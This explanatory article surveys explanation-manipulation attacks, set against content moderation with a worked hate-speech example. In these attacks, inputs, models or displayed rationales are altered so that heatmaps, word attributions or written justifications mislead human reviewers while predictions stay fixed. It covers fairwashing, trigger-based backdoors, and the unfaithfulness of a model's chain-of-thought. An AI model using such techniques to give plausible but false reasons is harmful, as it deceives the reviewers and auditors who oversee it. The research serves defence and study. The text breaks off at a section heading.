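# Explanation-Manipulation Attacks: Right Predictions, Wrong Reasons and Human Review

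## What a reviewer sees and what an explanation should show

An explanation-manipulation attack changes the reasons an AI system displays for a decision without changing the decision. A modern model computes its output from millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can read a reason off them directly. Researchers in explainable AI, a branch of machine learning, have therefore built methods to show people why a model produced a particular output, such as by colouring regions of a photograph or giving a sentence of justification. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first deliberate attack on these methods, in 2019. In that attack, a slight alteration to a picture left the model's label unchanged but produced a very different explanation.

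These attacks matter wherever a person checks a model's work, such as in content moderation. Platforms run classifiers (models that sort items into categories) over what users post, and human reviewers confirm or overturn some of the results. A reviewer who sees a reason next to the verdict may rely on it. An attack involves three separate things: what the model predicted, what it based the prediction on, and what the reviewer saw. The attack leaves the prediction unchanged and alters what the reviewer sees. Its effect on the basis for the prediction varies from case to case and is often hard to establish.

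### From upload to decision

Suppose a user posts "Immigrants are vermin. Drive them out of our town" with a drawing of rats climbing out of a suitcase. The platform uses Coop, a free review tool from ROOST that sits between a platform and its moderators. ROOST's announcement of the tool, *Meet Coop V.0*, describes the route such a post would take.

When a user uploads a post, the platform sends it to Coop with data about its author and context. One or more classifiers, which may be outside services or the platform's own models, then score the post. For example, a hate-speech classifier might return "hateful" with a score of 0.94. The label is the prediction, and the score is the model's confidence in it, which need not be a true probability. The platform's rules compare the score with thresholds and either trigger an automatic action or queue the post for human review.

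ROOST's *Coop User Guide* describes the reviewer's side of the process. A reviewer opens a queue and gets the oldest task in it. The screen shows the post, the account behind it, other content from the same account and any user reports. The reviewer can also consult the platform's written policies. According to the announcement, classifier scores and the rules that fired can appear there too. The reviewer picks an action, such as ignoring the flag or deleting the post. Coop logs who decided what and passes the decision to the platform, which carries it out. If the post's author appeals, a moderator looks again and can overturn the first decision.

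A reviewer who sees only a score and a rule name learns that a hate-speech classifier was confident, but not which part of the post led to the score. A platform decides which fields its reviewers see, so it could add one for highlighted words or for a written justification. Language models make written justifications easy to produce. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. ROOST has listed a connection to open safety models among its plans for Coop. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) surveys similar uses, including models that summarise the evidence for a moderator and draft an explanation based on the policy.

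### The kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods for classifiers produce an attribution, which gives each part of the input a number for its share of the credit for a prediction. The parts may be pixels, words or table columns.

For the drawing, the parts are pixels. To make a gradient heatmap, software computes how much a very small change to each pixel would change the model's score, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. If the "hateful" score is most sensitive to the pixels in the rats, the heatmap highlights the rats.

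LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the post with different words missing, records the model's score for each copy, and fits a weighted sum over the words that approximates those scores. Each word's weight is its score in the explanation. If copies without "vermin" score far lower than copies with it, "vermin" gets a large weight.

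SHAP uses Shapley values, a game theory rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it together, and treats the words in a post as the players. For each word, it estimates the average change in the model's score when that word is added to the possible combinations of the other words. The results add up to the difference between the post's score and a baseline score. To take made-up numbers, if the baseline is 0.10 and the post scores 0.94, there is 0.84 to divide among the words. "Vermin" might get 0.52, "drive them out" 0.22, "immigrants" 0.08 and the remaining words 0.02. Someone must also choose what replaces a missing word. Sarpong and Commey's mathematical survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), describes this as often the most consequential choice in a Shapley calculation.

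Highlighted words usually come from scores like these, but the screen marks only the top few words and leaves out the numbers. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that scoring single words can miss an effect that two parts of a text have together, and describes methods that score pairs of words or phrases instead. In the invented post, for example, "vermin" is hateful because it describes "immigrants", but it would be harmless in a notice about pest control.

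Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction even when nobody has tampered with them. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reviewer who notices an odd highlight therefore cannot infer an attack from it, and an attacker's manipulation can pass for ordinary disagreement between methods.

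A written rationale is different because a language model can produce one without measuring what the prediction depended on. For the post, it might read, "This compares immigrants to vermin and calls for their expulsion, which the policy on dehumanising speech forbids." Sun classifies such systems by the order in which they produce the label and the rationale. In a predict-then-explain system, the model fixes the label first and then writes a reason for it, so the reason cannot have caused the label. In an explain-then-predict system, the model writes the rationale first and then predicts the label from the post and the rationale together. Other systems learn to produce both jointly.

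In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model also writes out steps before its answer, but Sun notes that a coherent chain may still rationalise the answer instead of reflecting the factors that led to it. OpenAI says developers can review its moderation model's chain-of-thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. The research Sun reviews is a reason to be careful with that claim.

### Faithful, plausible, and right for the wrong reasons

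An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction in roughly those words because researchers kept running the two together, and Sun's thesis keeps it almost unchanged six years later. An explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose several classifiers all label the invented post "hateful", each for its own reasons:

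| What the prediction depended on | What the reviewer sees highlighted | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "vermin", "drive them out" | "vermin", "drive them out" | Yes | Yes |
| "immigrants" | "vermin", "drive them out" | No | Yes |
| "immigrants" | "immigrants" | Yes | No |
| "vermin", "drive them out" | "our town" | No | No |

The reviewer sees the same screen in the first two rows, so looking at it more closely will not distinguish the two cases. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

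Nor does it show that explanations are true when reviewers do better with them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a deliberately extreme system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, yet the highlights would have no connection to how the model works.

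Researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, the combination in the second row. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. Written rationales seem especially prone to this problem. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of models' self-explanations also measure plausibility.

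Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies, so it will always differ from the model's real computation on some input. They would prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. The table uses yes and no for convenience, although faithfulness is a matter of degree.

The classifier that depends on "immigrants" is right for the wrong reasons. Its prediction is correct, but naming a group is not hateful, so the word does not justify the prediction. Real systems are known to have this fault. Kath and colleagues, citing earlier work by Hartvigsen, report that toxicity classifiers commonly flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss harm expressed indirectly. Such a model would catch the invented post and might also flag "Immigrants run the bakery on our street."

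A model can be right for the wrong reasons whatever explanation the reviewer sees. If its prediction depends on "immigrants", the reviewer can notice the fault when the explanation faithfully highlights that word, but not when it falsely highlights "vermin". An attacker can also make a sound model look prejudiced by moving the highlight from "vermin" to "immigrants". Telling the two models apart requires an intervention test, such as replacing "immigrants" with another word and checking whether the prediction changes.

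### The attack, stated formally

Write x for the item, f(x) for the model's score, F(x) for the label that follows from it, and g(f, x) for the explanation that a tool computes from the model and the item. Baniecki and Biecek describe the simplest version as a swap of x for a slightly different x′ such that f(x′) ≈ f(x) while g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x). Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, a systematic review of these attacks, call the type "prediction-preserving" and treat it as a search problem. The attacker looks for an x′ that meets these conditions:

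- The label stays the same: F(x′) = F(x).
- The change stays hard to notice: d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d measures the distance between two inputs and ε is a small limit.
- The explanation moves. In an untargeted attack, the attacker makes the distance between g(f, x′) and the original g(f, x) as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an explanation t in advance and makes the distance between g(f, x′) and t as small as possible.

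An untargeted attack on the drawing succeeds if it produces any heatmap that misses the rats. A targeted attack might try to make the heatmap highlight the suitcase. Noppel and Wressnegger add a semi-targeted type, in which the goal depends on the item, such as inverting each heatmap so that the important regions look unimportant.

Requiring the same label is weaker than requiring the same score. If the score drops from 0.94 to 0.88, the post is still labeled "hateful", but a platform that routes posts by threshold might now send it to a person instead of acting automatically. The distance limit also only approximates what people notice. It works better for images, where nobody sees a pixel change by one shade, than for text, where a reader can see every replaced word.

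An attacker may instead leave the items alone and swap the model f for an altered f′. The conditions must then hold across many items. Noppel and Wressnegger give two versions. The altered model must either be nearly as accurate as the original on test data or agree with the original on nearly all inputs, including those the original gets wrong. The accuracy version is weaker because two equally accurate models can make mistakes on different posts. Finally, an attacker can replace the explanation tool g with some g′ and leave the model unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

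None of these conditions concerns what the model relied on. The model might give a slightly altered drawing the same label by relying on different features, and then the new heatmap could be perfectly faithful. Or the model might rely on the same features as before, and the new heatmap might be wrong.

### Who could carry it out

Noppel and Wressnegger sort attackers by what they control: the input, the model or the whole system. In moderation, four people fit that scheme.

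The uploader controls only the post, and sometimes only part of it. A copy of the model makes the search for x′ much easier but isn't always necessary. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack on image explanations that treats the model as a black box. The classifier still labels the post "hateful", but the uploader benefits if a reviewer sees the heatmap on the suitcase, doubts the label and clears the post as a false alarm.

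A model supplier controls the weights, the numbers that training sets. A platform that buys or downloads a classifier will presumably test its accuracy, so an altered model has to predict as well as an unaltered one. The supplier can also plant a backdoor, so that the model gives ordinary explanations until a particular pattern, known to the supplier, appears in the input.

An operator facing an audit has more freedom, because the operator may run both the model and the explanation tool, while the auditor may see only their output. The aim is usually fairwashing, which means giving acceptable reasons for decisions the model made on unacceptable ones. In one scheme that Noppel and Wressnegger describe, the operator keeps the biased model for the real predictions and trains a set of unbiased stand-ins. For each decision, the system shows an explanation of the stand-in whose prediction is closest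 to the biased model's. Standard explanation tools offer limited protection. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) cites earlier work in which attackers made LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hid a model's bias.

The remaining attacker can alter text between the model and the screen, for example an insider with write access to the database field that holds the rationale. This attacker needs no mathematics and no knowledge of the model. The edit changes only the reviewer's copy of the rationale and leaves the model's prediction, the basis for that prediction and the original rationale unchanged. Noppel and Wressnegger's whole-system attacker can interfere at any point in the pipeline, which covers this case in principle, but the system-level attacks they list are all fairwashing schemes.

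## Small changes to the input that change the explanation

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At the point (1, 0.98), the output is 1. Raising x₁ slightly raises the output by the same amount, while a small change to x₂ has no effect. The gradient, which lists these two sensitivities, is therefore (1, 0), and a gradient explanation attributes the output entirely to x₁. At (0.98, 1), the output is still 1, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation attributes the output entirely to x₂. The two points are only about 0.03 apart, so a small change to the input can shift the whole explanation from one input to the other without changing the output.

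Both explanations are correct. A gradient describes a model only very near one point, and these two points lie on either side of a kink, the line x₁ = x₂, where the output switches from one input to the other. Many image classifiers are full of kinks because their basic component is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The example needs only one ReLU, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A large network has so many ReLUs that a small step from almost any picture probably crosses some kinks. The attacker needs a step that changes the heatmap a lot but barely changes the prediction.

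### Moving a heatmap off its object

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned the search for such steps into an optimisation problem. (Surveys often date the work to 2019, when it appeared at a conference.) The attacker changes the heatmap as much as possible while keeping the label and moving no pixel value by more than ε. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three measures of the change, D:

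- In the top-k attack, the attacker lowers the combined importance of the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- In the mass-centre attack, the attacker moves the heatmap's centre of mass, which is the average position of its highlights, as far as possible.
- In the targeted attack, the attacker picks a region of the picture and raises its importance.

The attack software works out which way to move each pixel's value to increase D, moves every pixel half a unit that way, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. It does this 300 times. Among the versions that keep the label, it returns the one with the most altered heatmap.

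Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, all of which a small classifier called SqueezeNet had labelled correctly. They attacked three explanation methods: the simple gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the picture. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity for the picture with its activity for a reference image, then passes credit for the difference back to the pixels. As a baseline, the researchers also moved each pixel up or down by ε at random.

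With random noise alone at ε = 8, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000 on average, for every explanation method tested. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced both this overlap and the rank correlation much further, and by similar amounts. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. The predicted labels never changed, and the network's confidence did not change significantly.

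If random noise alone can push overlap below 30%, low overlap is a poor sign of an attack and probably a poor measure of what a viewer would notice. Ghorbani and colleagues found that noise left the overall shape of the heatmaps roughly intact. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change better than overlap or rank correlation did, and the mass-centre attack was the most effective on that measure. There are only individual examples of the targeted attack, because each picture needs its own target region. In one, the network still recognises a trailer truck while the heatmap highlights a cloud above it.

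Small perturbations can also change explanations that consist of training examples. Influence functions estimate which training pictures contributed most to a prediction. In a test on 200 pictures with a classifier that tells roses from sunflowers, a perturbation of size 8 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training pictures in the top five. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct prediction of a sunflower, but the pictures given as the explanation changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses.

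### Why the prediction can stay put

It isn't obvious that an attacker can disturb the explanation and spare the prediction. In a very simple model the two are tied together. Suppose a model takes a weighted sum of the pixels and bends the result, S = g(w·x). To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes each pixel's gradient by the fraction

(w·δ) g″(w·x) / g′(w·x).

The best choice for the attacker is δ = ε·sign(w), which pushes each pixel in the direction of its weight, but this also changes the score S the most. In this model every gradient changes by the same fraction, so a heatmap that shows only relative importance would not change.

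The formula still helps show how the effect grows with the size of the picture, as many tiny changes add up. With the attacker's best choice, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If w has length 1 and d equal weights, that sum is √d, so it is 10 for 100 pixels and 100 for 10,000. This fits the finding that the small pictures in CIFAR-10, another standard collection, resisted the attacks better than ImageNet photographs did.

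In a two-layer network, the direction that changes the score fastest can differ from the direction that changes the explanation fastest. The first mixes the weights of all the hidden units. Ghorbani and colleagues show that the direction that changes the gradient fastest follows the weights of just one unit, if the units' weight vectors are at right angles to one another. They then measured the angle between the two directions in a real network for 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and describe the directions as orthogonal (at right angles). An attacker can therefore move an input far in the direction that disturbs the explanation with little effect on the prediction.

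That result is fairly unsurprising, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and in a space with that many dimensions almost any two directions picked at random are nearly at right angles. The measurement shows that the two directions have no special alignment, which is enough for the attacker.

### Copying a heatmap from another picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal: to make the heatmap match a complete image of the attacker's choice. In one demonstration it spells out "this explanation was manipulated". Their method starts from the original picture x and adjusts it step by step to reduce the loss

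‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖².

Here x_adv is the altered picture, h is its heatmap and g is the network's output for all classes. The first term is small when the heatmap resembles the target, and the second is small when the outputs stay close to those for the original picture. γ weights the second term. The loss doesn't directly limit the size of the perturbation, which presumably stays small because the search begins at the original picture and a small change is enough.

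ReLUs make this search difficult. Improving the heatmap requires computing how the gradient would change if a pixel changed, which is a second derivative. A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. In the max example, the gradient is exactly (1, 0) all the way up to the line x₁ = x₂, so the second derivative on that side is zero and doesn't show that the gradient flips at the line.

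Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU during the search with a rounded version called softplus:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

When β is large, the curve nearly matches a ReLU but has a usable second derivative. In most runs, they raised β from 10 to 100 during the search. They then tested the final image on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues had used the same substitution earlier.

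They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, using VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. Each time, they drew two ImageNet pictures at random and altered one so that its heatmap would match the other's. In one example, the heatmaps of an altered dog picture closely match those of a cat under all six methods. Every altered picture kept its classification, and the median change in the network's output, measured across all classes, was on the order of 10⁻³. Three other network designs gave comparable results.

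The outputs for the two pictures differ by only about 0.001, so nearly any rule with thresholds would treat the pictures alike, and the reviewer would see only the heatmap change.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) and published its peer reviews. One reviewer objected that Ghorbani and colleagues had already introduced a targeted attack, but raised the paper's score after Dombrowski and colleagues replied. The objection is partly fair, because drawing importance towards a region was not new. But reproducing a whole heatmap is much more specific, and later work such as *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) credits Dombrowski and colleagues with extending the attack to preset patterns. Another reviewer pointed out that the algorithm applies only to explanations that have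 derivatives. LIME, which relies on sampling, is not among the six methods the paper attacks. The attacker also needs the network's weights.

### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues explain their results with geometry. All the inputs for which the network gives the winning class the same output form a surface. For max(x₁, x₂) = 1, this surface is two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (1, 1). The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface. An attacker who holds the output constant has to move along the surface, so the gradient's direction can change only as much as the surface bends along the way, and it changes abruptly at a sharp corner.

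Their Theorem 1 makes this exact. Let h(p) be the gradient at the input p, rescaled to length 1, and let p₀ be a nearby input on the same surface. Then

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d(p, p₀).

The left side is the change in the explanation. On the right, λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the surface in that neighbourhood, d(p, p₀) is the length of the shortest route from p to p₀ along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The theorem holds for networks built with softplus, as long as the gradient doesn't shrink towards zero and the nearby surface is in one piece.

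If softplus with β = 10 replaces the ReLU in the max example, the gradient goes from about (0.55, 0.45) at the first point to (0.45, 0.55) at the second. The surface's sharpest curvature is about 7 and the route is about 0.028 long, so the bound limits the change in the rescaled gradient to 0.2, almost exactly the actual change. At β = 100, the gradient goes from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.12, 0.88). The curvature reaches about 71 and the bound rises to 2, the greatest possible distance between two arrows of length 1, so it no longer rules anything out. As β grows without limit, the smoothed function approaches the original one, with its sharp corner.

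Two pictures can also look nearly identical and still be far apart along a surface that folds back on itself, in which case the bound permits a large change. But the theorem doesn't show that a damaging perturbation exists for any given picture. The evidence for that comes from the experiments. The theorem also covers only the gradient method, so Dombrowski and colleagues rely on experiments alone for the other methods. They propose smoothing as a defence because a smaller β tightens the bound.

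### Fragile explanation or fragile network?

The basic finding has held up, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat it as well documented that an attacker can produce arbitrary attributions while barely changing the prediction. Later researchers dispute where the weakness lies. Ghorbani and colleagues had already blamed the network, saying that their attacks do not show that the explanation methods are broken, since each heatmap correctly shows the network's sensitivity at its own input. Their account leaves open whether the model's reasons changed along with the heatmap.

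Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that the usual tests fail to separate the two weaknesses. Two pictures that look alike to a person can be quite different to the network. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made the network mislabel about half of the altered copies, and noise of up to 0.06 made it mislabel 85%. They propose counting two inputs as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. For each picture, they train a generator to produce such inputs and then average the differences between the heatmaps.

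To test the idea, they compared more and less accurate versions of the same networks, including two CIFAR-10 models with accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older measure of stability ranked integrated gradients last for the better model and fourth for the worse one, while the new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both. This supports their claim that older rankings partly reflect how well the network was trained, but it does not show that heatmaps are hard to change. Their limit on the difference in scores is loose because they deliberately set it high to find more neighbours. The criticism applies less to Dombrowski and colleagues, who kept the outputs almost constant.

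They also measured faithfulness by blanking out sets of pixels and checking whether the drop in the network's output matched those pixels' scores. Integrated gradients was among the less stable methods but did well on this test. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of a picture, was the second most stable method but the least faithful. This matters when choosing an explanation tool, since a heatmap may be stable only because it leaves out part of what the network does.

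### Swapping words in a text

Attackers on text classifiers replace whole words, usually with synonyms, and check after each replacement that the label has stayed the same.

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack called TextExplanationFooler, which needs the model's outputs and explanations but not its weights. Applied to the invented post about immigrants, it would first blank out one word at a time and rank the words by how much the explanation changes. If blanking "town" changes it most, the attack starts with "town". It looks up 15 near-synonyms, drops those that are a different part of speech, and tries the rest in the sentence. It discards any that change the label and keeps the one that changes the explanation most. It then goes on to the next word in the ranking, until it has replaced the permitted share of the text.

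They tested the attack on five collections of news articles and reviews, with six classifiers and three explanation methods: simple gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights (numbers inside the model that set how much each word draws on the others). In every combination, the attack changed the explanations more than random synonyms did. They compared explanations by the Pearson correlation of their word scores, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation. In a news item about a Romanian air base, replacing a few words lowered the correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label "World" fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

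The replacements in that item are a weak point of the method. "Romania" became "rumania", which is harmless, but "Rumsfeld" became "clinton", which makes the report false. In a film review, "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage". A reader would notice such words, and a moderator might think they were meant to evade a filter.

An uploader usually can't query a platform's classifier or see its explanations, so Ivankay and colleagues also tried attacks that don't require access to the target model. Texts altered to fool one model and explanation method also disturbed the explanations of others, clearly more than random synonyms did but less than a direct attack. They then compiled the most frequent replacements into a fixed list, such as "said" to "avowed" and "good" to "decent", and applied it to new texts without consulting any model. This also disturbed the explanations,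 although some replacements, such as "movie" to "cinematographic", are awkward.

In their follow-up, *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) make the replacements more natural by taking candidates from a language model that fills in a blank based on the surrounding words. For "press the delete key", the older attack produced "newspaper the delete key" and a correlation of 0.6, while the newer one produced "hit the delete key" and a correlation of −0.05. Across most models and datasets, the newer attack changed the explanation roughly 30% to 50% more for a given software-estimated change in meaning. But a word can fit the sentence and still change its meaning. In one sports story, the model replaced "week" with "playoffs" and "streak" with "steelers", and the software still rated the two versions 0.97 similar.

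### How much of the change is real

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest numbers comparing a word-swap attack with a random baseline. The attack, ExplainFooler, generates permissible swaps and picks the one that changes the explanation most, while the baseline picks one at random. The table shows the average rank correlation between the original and new explanations for sentences from film reviews, classified by DistilBERT, a small language model.

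| Share of words changed | Integrated gradients, attack | Integrated gradients, random | LIME, attack | LIME, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The attack works, but much of the drop in correlation comes from changing any words at all. With up to a tenth of the words changed, random swaps lower the correlation to about 0.8, and targeted swaps lower it by another 0.15. Sinha and colleagues also used a coarser measure, the share of words that stayed in the more important half of the sentence, and on it the attack has almost no advantage over random swaps. For integrated gradients, the share was 77% after the attack and 81% after random swaps at the lowest level of change, and 60% and 62% at the highest.

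The replacements sometimes also lowered a model's confidence. On the same film reviews, DistilBERT's average confidence in the correct label fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four replacements, while RoBERTa, a stronger model, stayed at 0.98. In one example, changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick" left the label as "negative" but lowered the confidence from 0.98 to 0.57.

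Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on how similarity between explanations is measured. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, attacked LIME's explanations of tweets and of patients' descriptions of symptoms. They counted an attack as successful when the similarity between the old and new word lists fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the attack on the symptom descriptions succeeded 98% of the time under the Jaccard index, which measures how many words the two lists share. It succeeded 24% of the time under a version of rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top of the list. It always succeeded under their version of Kendall's tau, which counts the positions where the lists differ. They attributed this last result to LIME's random sampling, which reorders the list even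 without an attack.

These measures also treat a synonym as a completely different word. When "vomit" becomes "puked" in the text and then in the explanation, the standard Jaccard index records one word lost and another gained, yet a reader learns the same thing from both lists. Burger (2025), in *Quantifying True Robustness*, gave partial credit for synonyms and scored the finished attacks again. These are the average success rates before and after:

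| Similarity measure | Tweets, standard | Tweets, synonyms credited | Symptoms, standard | Symptoms, synonyms credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 54% | 1% | 64% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule (distance each word moves) | 59% | 3% | 67% | 2% |
| Kendall's tau | 98% | 88% | 100% | 96% |
| Rank-biased overlap, weighted to the top | 30% | 27% | 18% | 17% |

The collapse in the first two rows probably overstates how safe LIME is. Burger rescored attacks that had been found without accounting for synonyms, and a real attacker could adapt. Another paper, by Burger and colleagues, tested an attack that used synonym-aware measures from the start of the search. At the 50% threshold on the symptom descriptions, it succeeded 2% of the time under the Jaccard index but 60% under Spearman's footrule, though the two papers may not weight synonyms in exactly the same way.

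The last row is the most relevant to a reviewer who sees only a few highlighted words. If an uploader replaces "vermin" with "pests" and the highlight moves to "pests", the explanation has hardly changed. The attack matters when the highlight moves off the insult altogether. By the measure closest to that, the attack succeeded in roughly a sixth to a quarter of cases.

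## Moving the heatmap of a vision-language model

The image attacks in the previous section targeted classifiers with a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model handles pictures and text together, so a platform can describe its categories in words instead of training a new classifier, and can get a heatmap for any phrase. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, present X-Shift, an attack that tries to move these heatmaps without changing the model's label. They tested it on CLIP, a widely used model that OpenAI released in 2021.

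### How CLIP produces a label and a heatmap

CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a text into an embedding of the same length. Training on pictures and captions from the web makes a picture's embedding more similar to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions. Cosine similarity measures how similar two embeddings are, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

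*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how to use CLIP as a classifier. The user writes one text per class, and CLIP computes the picture's similarity to each. It then divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose the drawing of rats has a similarity of 0.27 to "a hateful cartoon" and 0.24 to "a harmless cartoon". With a temperature of 0.01, "hateful" gets a probability of 95%, compared with 51% without the division.

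X-Shift attacks versions of CLIP that cut each picture into square patches. A picture 224 pixels wide becomes a grid of 7 × 7 patches in ViT-B/32, 14 × 14 in ViT-B/16 and 16 × 16 in ViT-L/14. The network represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates the tokens and passes information between them. One extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole picture. After the last layer, CLIP computes the picture's embedding from the class token alone.

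The heatmap comes from the patch tokens. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) define it as a similarity map in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*. They compute the similarity between each patch's final embedding and the text's embedding, rescale the results, and stretch the grid to the size of the picture. If the patches with the rats match the text best, they are highlighted most strongly.

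### Why the label can stay while the heatmap moves

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP's final patch tokens do not enter the matching score used to choose a label, so a similarity map built from them can highlight features that the prediction did not use. Someone who could overwrite these tokens directly could produce any heatmap without changing the predicted probabilities. The tokens also match local content weakly, which *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) attributes to training that explicitly optimises only the class token.

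An attacker who can alter only pixels has a harder job, because every pixel can affect both the heatmap and the label. *TraceCLIP* (2026) explains that the patches influence the class token through self-attention, the mechanism by which tokens exchange information. The attacker therefore needs pixel changes that alter the final patch tokens a lot but mostly cancel out in the class token. The curvature bound doesn't apply to a similarity map. It limited how far the heatmap could move in the earlier gradient attacks, where the heatmap was computed from the prediction itself.

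Babadi and Karimipour chose similarity maps partly because they consider them faithful, but evidence from unaltered pictures counts against this. Li and colleagues scaled similarity maps from 0 to 100 and compared the average score on the object with the average on the background. For the three models that X-Shift attacks, the object scored 17 to 28 points lower than the background on each of four image collections. The few unaltered examples that Babadi and Karimipour show do highlight the object, but they are weaker evidence than these averages.

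Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly. They removed pixels from ImageNet pictures in the order the heatmap ranked them and, in a separate test, added pixels in the same order. If a heatmap is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. Their score is the average accuracy during insertion minus the average during deletion. MaskCLIP, a close relative of the plain similarity map, scored 0.05, a corrected map by Li and colleagues scored 0.07, and Grad-ECLIP, which uses gradients to measure what reaches the class token, scored 0.14. A reviewer with a similarity map may therefore have a poor explanation of the prediction even without an attack.

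### What X-Shift optimises

The attacker first picks a target text. In the main example, CLIP labels a picture "bench" and the target is "ground". Software then changes the pixels step by step to reduce a loss with four terms:

L = L_xai + λ_pred L_pred + λ_patch L_patch + λ_ent L_entropy.

The λs set how much each term counts. Here, s_i is the similarity between patch i and the target text, and P is the number of patches.

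- The explanation term is L_xai = −(1/K) Σ_top s_i + α · (1/(P − K)) Σ_rest s_i. It rewards a high similarity to "ground" in the K patches that match it best and a low similarity everywhere else.
- The prediction term, L_pred, is the negative logarithm of the probability of "bench", computed from the class token. It grows when the original label becomes less likely.
- The patch term, L_patch, penalises every patch in which another class's text beats "ground" or comes within a set margin of it. Even a patch that shows the bench should match "ground" better.
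- The entropy term, L_entropy, is meant to concentrate the heatmap on a few patches so that it doesn't look diffuse.

After each step, the software keeps only the k largest pixel changes, undoes the rest and brings all values back into the valid range.

At least one of the printed formulas must be wrong. The entropy term is smallest when the heatmap is spread evenly, which is the opposite of its purpose, and the update moves the pixels in the direction that *raises* the loss. These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the code, but implementing the formulas as printed would produce a different attack.

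### How far the heatmaps moved

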